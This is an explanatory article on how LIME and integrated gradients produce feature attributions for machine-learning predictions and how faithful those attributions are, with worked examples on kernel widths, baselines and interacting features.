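# LIME and integrated gradients: how feature attribution explanations work and how faithful they are

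## Feature attributions and what it means for one to be faithful

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a word in an email, a pixel in a photograph, an applicant's income) a number for the part it played in the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Researchers still dispute how well these numbers describe what the model does.

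### Models, gradients and attributions

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x1, ..., xd) and returns one number, the score. In a classifier, the score is usually the probability of one class or the raw number from which the model computes that probability. An attribution is a second list of the same length, whose i-th entry stands for the contribution of feature xi to the score f(x). Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a baseline x′, a reference input such as an all-black image, because people who credit or blame a cause compare what happened with a case in which the cause was absent.

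Attribution is easy for a linear model f(x) = w1x1 + ... + wdxd. The coefficient wi is how much the score rises per unit of xi, and the product wixi is how much xi adds to the score for a given input. A deep network has no such coefficients, and the closest equivalent is its gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xi. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the score changes when xi alone changes very slightly. Unlike the gradient of a linear model, which is the same everywhere, a network's gradient varies from one input to the next.

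The output's sensitivity to a feature is the rate at which it changes with that feature, while the feature's attribution is the amount it contributes to the output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a paper on neural networks in geoscience, distinguishes the two by their units, with sensitivity in units of output per unit of input and attribution in units of output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example in which the two rank the features in opposite order. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The second investment has a much higher rate of return, but if the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts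 for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Both rankings are correct, and an investor could use the rates to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions to see where the final capital came from.

LIME and integrated gradients are both post-hoc methods, which explain a model after it has been trained, without changing it. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on the foundations of explainable AI, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer readable models where feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent of a large language model.

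Both methods are also local, meaning that they explain one prediction. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and a feature that matters there may be irrelevant to a particular input. The two methods need different access to the model. LIME only sends inputs to the model and reads the scores, so it works on any classifier. This includes a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), whose score changes in steps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients needs the model's gradients. Standard software computes these for a neural network, but an outsider who can reach the network only through a web service cannot get them.

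### Why people wanted them

The best-known argument for such explanations comes from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in old internet discussion groups, using single words as features. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held out from training, which would normally be reason enough to trust it. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

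Held-out accuracy could not reveal the problem, because the held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same quirk. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested the classifier on 819 web pages about each subject. It classified 57.3% of them correctly, where guessing would get about 50%. They trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not generalise. This version classified 69.0% of the web pages correctly, but its held-out accuracy was lower than the first version's, at 88.6%. Choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one that did worse on the web pages.

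Another hope was that a list of influential features would show a developer when a model had picked up an accidental correlation, such as one between patients' ID numbers and their diagnoses in a hospital's records. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to use attributions to debug networks, show doctors which part of a scan led to a recommendation, and extract rules that people could use elsewhere.

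### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose LIME had listed "church" and "scripture" instead, while the classifier went on using "Posting". Readers would have found the explanation sensible and trusted a bad classifier because of it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard names for the two properties involved. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction.

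Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people cannot test faithfulness by judging whether an explanation looks right, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better user performance does not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model works.

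When an explanation looks odd, either the model or the explanation method may be at fault. In the newsgroup case, the count for "Posting" and the model's collapse on web pages both fit LIME's explanation, but such evidence is usually unavailable. Readable models don't entirely avoid this problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing, and cite the example of attention weights, the numbers some networks use to weight parts of their input. Researchers had treated these weights as explanations until experiments cast doubt on that use.

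They also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so one can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to know how far we can rely on an explanation, and for which models and inputs.

### Three questions about one prediction

"Reasoning process" is a vague phrase, and Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no standard definition of one or standard way to compare two. A narrower approach is to choose a question about f that has a definite answer and check the attribution against that answer. Three such questions recur in the literature.

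One way to measure a feature's effect is to remove it and subtract the new score from f(x). Most models cannot accept an input with a missing value, so a method has to simulate the removal. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods, including LIME, all simulate removal but differ in how they do it, so the effect of removing a feature has several definitions. Some methods put in a neutral value, some average over values from the data, and some train a separate model for each set of features.

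The gradient measures how the model's output changes when a feature changes slightly. People need it to find input changes that alter the output, for instance to build an adversarial example, an input with a tiny change that causes a large error.

If the output is to be divided among the features, their contributions must add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. This property is called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it clearly desirable when the size of the score matters, as when a model sets an insurance premium.

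For a linear model with zero as both the stand-in value and the baseline, the removal question and the sharing question have the same answer, wᵢxᵢ, and the gradient differs from it only by the factor xᵢ. When features interact, the answers differ. An example is a function from Sundararajan and colleagues, f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). If a cake takes one egg and one cup of flour, and a kitchen has one egg and three cups of flour, the score is the number of cakes the kitchen can make, which is 1.

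Near this input, x1 is the smaller number, so f equals x1 and the gradient is (1, 0). A little more egg would make a little more cake, but a little more flour would make no difference. Removal gives (1, 1) instead, because setting x1 to 0 gives min(0, 3) = 0 and setting x2 to 0 gives min(1, 0) = 0, so losing either feature lowers the score by 1. These values add up to 2, but the score is only 1, so they cannot be shares of it.

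Even here, there is more than one way to share the output between the features. Integrated gradients gives all of it to x1, for attributions of (1, 0). The Shapley value, a feature's average effect on the output when features are added in every possible order, gives ½ to each, because whichever feature is added second accounts for the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these two results "somewhat subjective".

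The attribution (1, 0) gives the exact effect of small changes but not the effect of removal. A reader who took the 0 for x2 to mean that the model could do without x2 would be mistaken, even though the attribution was calculated correctly. No list of two numbers can predict every removal here, because the entries would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that attributions from integrated gradients, one-at-a-time removal and three related methods match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only if the model is linear or behaves as if it were. A list with one number per feature cannot also record how the features interact.

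The attribution also depends on the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the product x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives (½, ½) with baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0), since only x2 then differs from the baseline. Each attribution is correct relative to its own baseline, although the model and the prediction are the same.

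### Definitions that remain unsettled

Such cases also arise in lending. US lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant their principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) works through a refusal with the same structure as the cake. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score (measured in log-odds), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-style division gives 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would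 give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by removing them one at a time does not always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one leaves the penalty unchanged, so both factors score zero.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation. An attribution has to be accurate about the model, but its numbers could be read as a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the few that matter. Two common tests of such a selection can disagree. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when one deletes the selected features, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall when one keeps only those features, and a small fall is good. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), selecting x1 alone gives the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible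 sufficiency, because the score drops from 1 to 0 both times. But once someone specifies how the numbers should be read, the model's behaviour determines whether they are accurate.

Moshkovitz and colleagues report that explainability researchers have no consensus on what an explanation is and no agreed formal definition of a feature-based explanation. They had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% gave a formal definition of what they were trying to achieve. These figures are rough, since the team checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but the gap between the 11% and the other two figures is too wide for that to matter much.

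They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Still, about three quarters found the explanations at least moderately helpful. People who like such tools may have been more likely to reply. Finding an explanation helpful is also not evidence that it is faithful, as the punctuation example shows.

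Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that current methods "do not address well-defined problems". Their main evidence is that popular methods assign importance to features that are statistically independent of the prediction target. This is a serious failing if the user wants to learn about the data, but the attribution can still be faithful to the model, because a model can use such a feature, for example to cancel out noise in another one.

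Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research should put definitions first, even though deep learning did well while its theory lagged behind. Deep learning could track its progress by the accuracy of its predictions, they say, and explanation research has no comparable measure. LIME is one of their examples of what goes wrong without definitions. Its user has to choose how large a neighbourhood of the input to examine, without an explicit account of what aspect of the explanation that choice should control.

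## How LIME builds an explanation

LIME removes features in many random combinations, rather than one at a time, and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution. Users can choose several of the settings, and some of these choices change the attribution.

### From an input to a list of coefficients

LIME first divides the input into interpretable components, which are units that a person can recognise and LIME can switch on or off. These components may differ from the features the model uses. A text classifier may convert each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that a reader can't interpret, but LIME's components are still the words. For an image, the components are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, even though the network takes three colour values for every pixel.

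A list z′ of zeros and ones records which components are on, so the original input corresponds to a list of ones. LIME makes altered copies of the input by switching off components at random. The version that Ribeiro and colleagues published first picks how many components to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. LIME turns each list z′ back into an input z that the model can read, such as an email with some words missing or a photograph with some patches greyed out, and records the model's score f(z).

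The running time depends mainly on the number of copies and the speed of the model. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

Some copies keep most of the original input and others keep almost none of it. LIME therefore gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original, using an exponential kernel:

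π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D(x, z) is the distance between the original input x and the copy z, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance 0 has weight 1, a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ has weight 0.02. With a small σ, only copies close to the original affect the fit, while a very large σ gives all copies about equal weight.

LIME then fits a linear model to the weighted copies, with the zeros and ones as inputs and the original model's scores as targets. Each coefficient estimates how much the score rises when that component is present. Suppose a random forest gives a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME's coefficients for the words "Host" and "NNTP" are 0.14 and 0.12. The linear model predicts that deleting both words would lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. Anyone with access to the forest can check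 this by running it on the post without those words.

If there are several classes, LIME fits a separate linear model for each. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for a picture of an acoustic guitar. The Inception classifier gave the picture a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The patches that counted most towards "electric guitar" were on the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments, so the mistake seemed reasonable.

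### The objective and the K-Lasso step

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation. The explanation ξ(x) is the model g, out of a family G of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g matches f near the input, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The family G could contain decision trees, with Ω as the depth of the tree, but LIME normally uses linear models g(z′) = w·z′, where w is the list of coefficients. L is then the weighted squared error

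L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

with the sum running over all the altered copies. The complexity penalty Ω is zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite if it has more, which limits the explanation to K components. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly used 6 or 10, on the grounds that nobody can take in hundreds of weights.

Finding the best K components exactly would mean comparing every possible selection, and there are more than 10 quadrillion ways to choose 10 words from 200. LIME instead uses an approximation that Ribeiro and colleagues call K-Lasso. The lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which makes many of them exactly zero. Under a heavy penalty they are all zero, and components enter the model as the penalty decreases. LIME uses this sequence to select K components, then refits them by least squares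 without the lasso penalty, which would make their coefficients too small.

The LIME package for Python no longer runs the paper's algorithm by default, though it still offers K-Lasso as an option. According to its documentation, when asked for up to six components, it adds them one at a time, choosing whichever improves the fit most. For more than six, it fits all the components at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The final fit is a ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and so pulls them slightly towards zero. It also includes an intercept, a constant term that the published formula for g lacks.

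### Text, images and tables

In text, switching a word off deletes every occurrence of it, so a word that appears four times is one component. This suits a classifier that ignores word order. For other classifiers, the user can make each occurrence a separate component, which the software switches off by replacing it with a nonsense word.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the image version in detail. The quickshift algorithm groups pixels by colour and position into superpixels, about 100 for a typical image. LIME makes 1,000 altered images by default, switching off each superpixel with probability ½. It fills each switched-off superpixel with that superpixel's average colour, whereas the 2016 paper used grey. Users usually look at the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

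Replacing a patch with its average colour is convenient, but it changes very little if the patch is already uniform. If a model relies on a patch of plain blue sky, the image stays almost the same after the replacement, so the patch's coefficient can be near zero even though the patch matters. Garreau and Mardaoui point out this risk. The user can choose a fixed colour such as black instead, but the altered images will then be less like the ones the model learned from.

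Tables need extra steps because a number such as an income has no obvious "off" state. According to the source file *lime tabular*, the software by default splits each numerical column at its quartiles into four bins, each holding about a quarter of the training rows. To make an altered row, it draws a bin for every column, in proportion to how common each bin is in the training data, and converts the bin back into a number. A component is on if the altered row falls in the same bin as the original row in that column, and off otherwise. The software generates 5,000 rows by default.

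LIME counts income as "on" whenever it falls in the applicant's bin, so the explanation hides any differences in how the model treats incomes within that bin. Suppose one bin runs from $40,000 to $65,000, and a lender's model refuses everyone who earns less than $50,000. Two applicants who earn $45,000 and $55,000 and are otherwise alike would get almost the same coefficient for income, although the model refuses one and accepts the other. LIME also samples each column separately, so it can produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history.

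If the user turns the bins off, the software draws each numeric value from a normal distribution, centred by default on the column's average in the training data rather than on the row it is explaining. The coefficient then becomes a slope, the change in score per standard deviation of the feature, so it measures sensitivity instead of something like a contribution.

### How wide the neighbourhood is by default

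The kernel width is supposed to make the explanation local, and its default depends on the type of data. The code takes the square root of the published kernel, so the weight is exp(−D²/2σ²), which falls more slowly with distance than the paper's formula at the same width. The last two columns of the table below give the resulting weights.

| Data | Distance | Default width σ | Weight with half the components off | Weight with all of them off |
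|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | cosine × 100 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Images | cosine | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Tables | Euclidean | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The text and image defaults have the same effect because the text code multiplies the distance by 100. Cosine distance here depends only on the fraction of components that are off, rising from 0 when all are on to 1 when all are off.

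The default kernel width for tables is much larger. A row that differs from the original in every column still counts 41% as much as the original. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give the same default and conclude that it "cannot be regarded as truly local". The version of LIME for the programming language R uses the square root of the number of features, without the 0.75 factor, according to SLDS LMU's *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood*. In the Python kernel, that width would raise the 41% to 61%.

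Other packages have their own defaults. A wrapper for the image version, DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image*, sets the width to 25 instead of 0.25, apparently carrying over the text setting without multiplying the distances by 100. On cosine distances between 0 and 1, this gives every altered image a weight above 0.999, so the kernel has almost no effect. DEEL-AI's explainability library uses a width of 45 with Euclidean distance, and 150 samples instead of 1,000. A paper that reports only that it "used LIME" could have used any of these settings. The documentation of ELI5, another Python library with its own LIME, warns that changing the size of the neighbourhood can produce opposite explanations.

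### The cake with two kernels

In the cake example, min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), the egg and the flour are each either kept or replaced with 0, which gives four on/off combinations. The score is 1 when both are kept and 0 otherwise.

If all four combinations have equal weight, each coefficient is the average score with that ingredient minus the average score without it. With the egg, the average score is ½ (1 with flour and 0 without). Without the egg, it is 0. The coefficient for the egg is therefore ½, and the coefficient for the flour is ½ by the same reasoning. The intercept must be −¼ for the linear model's average to match the true average of ¼. For the actual input, the linear model gives −¼ + ½ + ½ = ¾, but the true score is 1.

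The default image kernel gives a different result. It gives the combinations with one ingredient missing a weight of 0.503 and the one with both missing a weight of 0.0003, so the latter hardly affects the fit. The linear model can match the other three scores almost perfectly because it has three adjustable numbers (two coefficients and an intercept). Both coefficients are 0.999 and the intercept is −0.998. With 1,000 samples, the ridge penalty lowers the coefficients to about 0.98.

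The table below adds results for the default kernel for tabular data on the same four combinations. R², which the software reports with each explanation, measures fit and is 1 when the linear model matches every weighted score exactly. All the figures leave out the ridge penalty.

| Kernel | Each coefficient | Intercept | Linear model's score for the input (true score 1) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
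| Equal weights | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Table default | 0.61 | −0.37 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Image default | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 |

The model, the input and the replacement value are the same in every row, so the results differ only because of the kernel width. The result with equal weights matches the Shapley value, while the narrow kernel gives the effect of removing one ingredient at a time. Both are useful to know, but LIME presents them in the same way, so a reader who doesn't know the kernel width can't tell which one they are seeing.

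A linear model can have a high R² and still make impossible predictions. With the narrow kernel, R² is almost perfect, yet the model predicts −1 cakes from an empty kitchen. This error barely lowers R² because the kernel gives that combination almost no weight.

The width matters this much partly because there are only two components. In an image with 100 superpixels, nearly every altered copy has between 40 and 60 of them off, and the default weights for those copies only range from 0.34 to 0.67. If two superpixels worked like the egg and the flour and the other 98 were irrelevant, each of the two would get a coefficient close to ½ at the default width. Garreau and Mardaoui found the same when they ran LIME on a simple shape detector whose shape lay across two superpixels. So the default image kernel does not fix what LIME measures about the model either, because its effect depends on how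 finely the software divides the image.

### Choosing a few predictions to represent the model

Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted people to be able to judge whole models. They assumed that a person would look at only a small number of explanations, B, and called their method for choosing those explanations submodular pick.

It begins by running LIME on many inputs and collecting the results in a table W, with a row for each input and a column for each component. The entry Wij is the absolute value of component j's coefficient in the explanation of input i. Each component then gets a global importance, the square root of its column total:

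Ij = √(Σi Wij)

A set of explanations V covers a component if the component has a non-zero coefficient in at least one of them. The value of the set is the total importance of the components it covers, and submodular pick looks for the set of at most B explanations with the highest value. Covering a component more than once adds no value. In the paper's example of five documents and five words, the second document's explanation covers the second and third words. The third document's explanation would add no new words, so the method picks the fifth next. The second and fifth explanations together cover every word but one.

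Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case. Submodular pick builds the set greedily, adding whichever explanation raises the value most at each step. The value is submodular, meaning an explanation adds less the more explanations the set already contains. A classic theorem guarantees that the greedy set for such a function reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

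Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. Each feature was more common in one class in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. The simulated user looked at B explanations from each forest, distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick found the better forest more often than any other combination they tried. Its advantage over LIME with randomly chosen inputs was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

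The simulated user recognised every artificial feature on sight. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested real people, who could not be expected to do this. The method also depends on explanations being short. A component counts as covered if its coefficient is non-zero, however small, so if LIME keeps every component, a single explanation covers all of its own components. Images pose a further difficulty because the tenth superpixel of one photograph is unrelated to the tenth superpixel of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing superpixels by features such as colour histograms, but left this to later work.

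### Limits that the LIME paper acknowledged

Ribeiro and colleagues named two situations in which LIME fails even when it runs as intended. One is a poor choice of components. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone is a property of the whole picture, so no list of present and absent superpixels can express it. LIME would still return coefficients and highlight some part of the photograph.

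LIME also fails when the model is strongly curved close to the input, because even the best-fitting linear model may then be unfaithful. The cake is a mild case, because no linear model can reproduce all four combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed estimating how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user that estimate, and R² serves this purpose in the software. A low R² is a useful warning, but as the empty kitchen shows, a high one means only that the linear model fits the copies that carry weight, which may not be the right ones to look at.

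### Repairs

Many later methods keep LIME's outline but change either how it makes altered copies or what kind of model it fits. HF-LIME (for "high-fidelity"), which Shrestha and colleagues introduced for tabular data in December 2025, changes both. It draws rows directly from a ball around the input, with the kernel setting how many fall at each distance, whereas LIME draws rows from across the whole dataset and then gives distant ones less weight. This sampling method comes from LEMON, which Collaris and colleagues published in 2023. HF-LIME also replaces the linear model with multivariate adaptive regression splines, which join straight pieces at bends and can include interactions between features.

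Shrestha and colleagues compared the three methods on five datasets, including medical and credit data, with three types of classifier and six kernel widths. For each prediction, they drew 50,000 points near the input and measured the typical gap (root mean squared error) between the simple model and the classifier. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON still fits a linear model, so a large part of the improvement comes from sampling close to the input.

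The advantage was not uniform. For a neural network on breast cancer data, at LIME's default width, the errors were 0.985 for LIME, 0.228 for LEMON and 0.287 for HF-LIME. LIME's error is worse than that of a model that always predicted 0.5, which could never be off by more than 0.5 because the scores are probabilities. A linear model fitted to rows from all over the dataset can evidently be useless near the input it is meant to explain. These errors measure how closely each simple model follows the classifier. HF-LIME then adds up the coefficients of all the pieces that involve a feature to get a single number for it, and the errors do not measure whether that number is faithful.

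Sampling in a ball also changes what the explanation measures. The egg is the scarcer ingredient at every point within about 1.4 of the input of one egg and three cups of flour, so the score is exactly x1 in any ball smaller than that. A linear model fitted there has slopes of (1, 0), the same as the gradient, and assigns the flour no weight. LIME gives the flour the same coefficient as the egg because its altered copies include some with no flour. A repair can therefore make the linear model far more accurate near the input but less informative about what would happen if a feature were missing.

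## How integrated gradients computes an attribution

The gradient's main weakness is that it can be close to zero even for the features that produced the score. The slopes of a linear model fitted very close to an input have the same weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to avoid this problem.

### Saturation

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives an example with a single feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU (rectified linear unit), a building block of many neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. Moving x from the baseline of 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because a small change in x there doesn't change the score.

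Researchers call this flattening saturation, and it is common in image networks. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) faded in a picture of a harvester from plain grey and recorded the score that the Inception-v3 network gave the correct class. Nearly all of the rise came in the first third of the fade, so the gradient at the finished picture measures the slope of the flat part that follows.

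### The formula and why the attributions add up

Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. A number α, running from 0 to 1, marks how far along the line a point is. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral averages the feature's partial derivative along the line, and the formula multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is ½ and the change is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the increase in the score.

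Completeness follows from two standard results in calculus. Write h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the score at point α on the line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in h is the integral of its rate of change:

f(x) − f(x′) = h(1) − h(0) = ∫₀¹ h′(α) dα

By the chain rule, that rate is a sum with one term per feature:

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

The chain rule splits the change in f along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x into one term per feature. Integrating each term gives that feature's attribution, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). This requires the gradient to exist at almost every point on the line. In a ReLU network, the gradient is undefined only at the bends, where the function's slope changes abruptly, and the line normally crosses these bends rather than running along them.

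In the cake example, the point α on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3) represents a kitchen with α eggs and 3α cups of flour. Eggs limit the number of cakes at every point after the start, so the gradient there is (1, 0). The egg gets an attribution of 1 × 1 = 1, and the flour gets 3 × 0 = 0.

The derivation doesn't require a straight line. Any smooth path from x′ to x gives attributions with the same total, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the resulting methods "path methods". But how that total is divided between features depends on the path. If the kitchen gets its egg before its flour, the score rises only while the flour is arriving, so egg gets an attribution of 0 and flour gets 1. If the flour comes first, egg gets 1 and flour gets 0. Averaging the attributions from the two orders gives each ingredient its Shapley value, ½. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because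 it is the simplest path and, they argued, the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike.

### Computing it in practice

For a real network, software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, ..., m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because its output was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′) and using more steps if they do not. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where the true attribution is 1, 20 steps give 0.9 and 200 steps give 0.99. The check covers only the total, so it would miss errors on two features that cancel out.

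The user also has to choose whether to explain a class's probability or its raw score, because the two can produce different attributions for the same network, input and baseline. Miglani and colleagues point out that softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, multiplies the gradient of the class's raw score by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class. This factor approaches zero as p approaches 1, so the parts of the path where p is close to 1 contribute less when the user explains the probability.

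### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that readers can treat the attributions as shares of the output. The baseline should also contain no signal. A picture of a microscope, altered slightly to fool the network, might score zero for "elephant", but if it were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph would partly reflect the microscope. For images, they suggest a black image or random noise, and find that attributions computed with the black image may show edges more cleanly.

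With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the input gets zero attribution however the model uses it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the example of a model that recognises a blackbird by its black feathers. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show that a baseline of any single colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. Averaging the results for a black and a white baseline removes the guaranteed zeros, since no pixel matches both.

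The table sets out the common choices.

| Baseline | Question the attribution answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Which pixels account for the score, compared with a dark, empty picture? | Black pixels get zero |
| White image | Which pixels account for the score, compared with a bright, empty picture? | White pixels get zero |
| Blurred copy of the input | Which details account for the score, given the rough layout? | Pixels similar to their neighbours get little |
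| Random noise | Which pixels account for the score, compared with a picture without structure? | The result varies from one draw to the next |
| Training examples | What sets this input's score apart from the scores of typical inputs? | Needs many samples, and contributions can cancel |
| All-zero embedding (text) | Which words account for the score, compared with vectors that carry no word? | It is not a text the model could receive |

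Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero embedding by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. For images, an all-zero baseline may not be black, because many networks take rescaled pixel values. In Miglani and colleagues' experiments, it was grey.

In medical data, zero can be an extreme value. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were 0, a zero baseline would give it no attribution for the predicted high risk, even though that level would be fatal. An average can also be a poor baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that the average state of a physical system may never occur, so a model trained on real states would have had no examples of it. For brain recordings,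 *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) compares a zero baseline, which represents no signal, with noise that has the same mean and variance as the training data but lacks its patterns in time.

Some later methods deliberately use the kind of baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues warned against. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one called boundary-based integrated gradients, which uses the nearest input that the model puts in another class as its baseline. The attribution then shows what separates the original input from that neighbor, which is reasonable to ask but different from asking what makes the input, say, an elephant.

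### Averaging over training examples

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing one baseline by averaging over many. Their method, expected gradients, is the average of integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

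Each sample requires only one gradient, computed at a random point on the line between a random training example and the input. The attributions add up to the score at the input minus the average score of the training examples.

Averaging over baselines changes what the attributions mean. Suppose one baseline is a kitchen with three eggs and one cup of flour. It can make one cake, as can the kitchen with one egg and three cups, so the attributions for the second kitchen must add up to 0. Halfway between them is a kitchen with two of each, which could make two cakes. Integrated gradients gives the flour +1 for the rise to two cakes and the egg −1 for the fall back to one. With an empty kitchen as the baseline, the egg gets 1 and the flour gets 0. Averaging the two sets of attributions gives the egg 0 and the flour ½. The egg gets zero because its two attributions cancel, even though there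 would be no cake without it.

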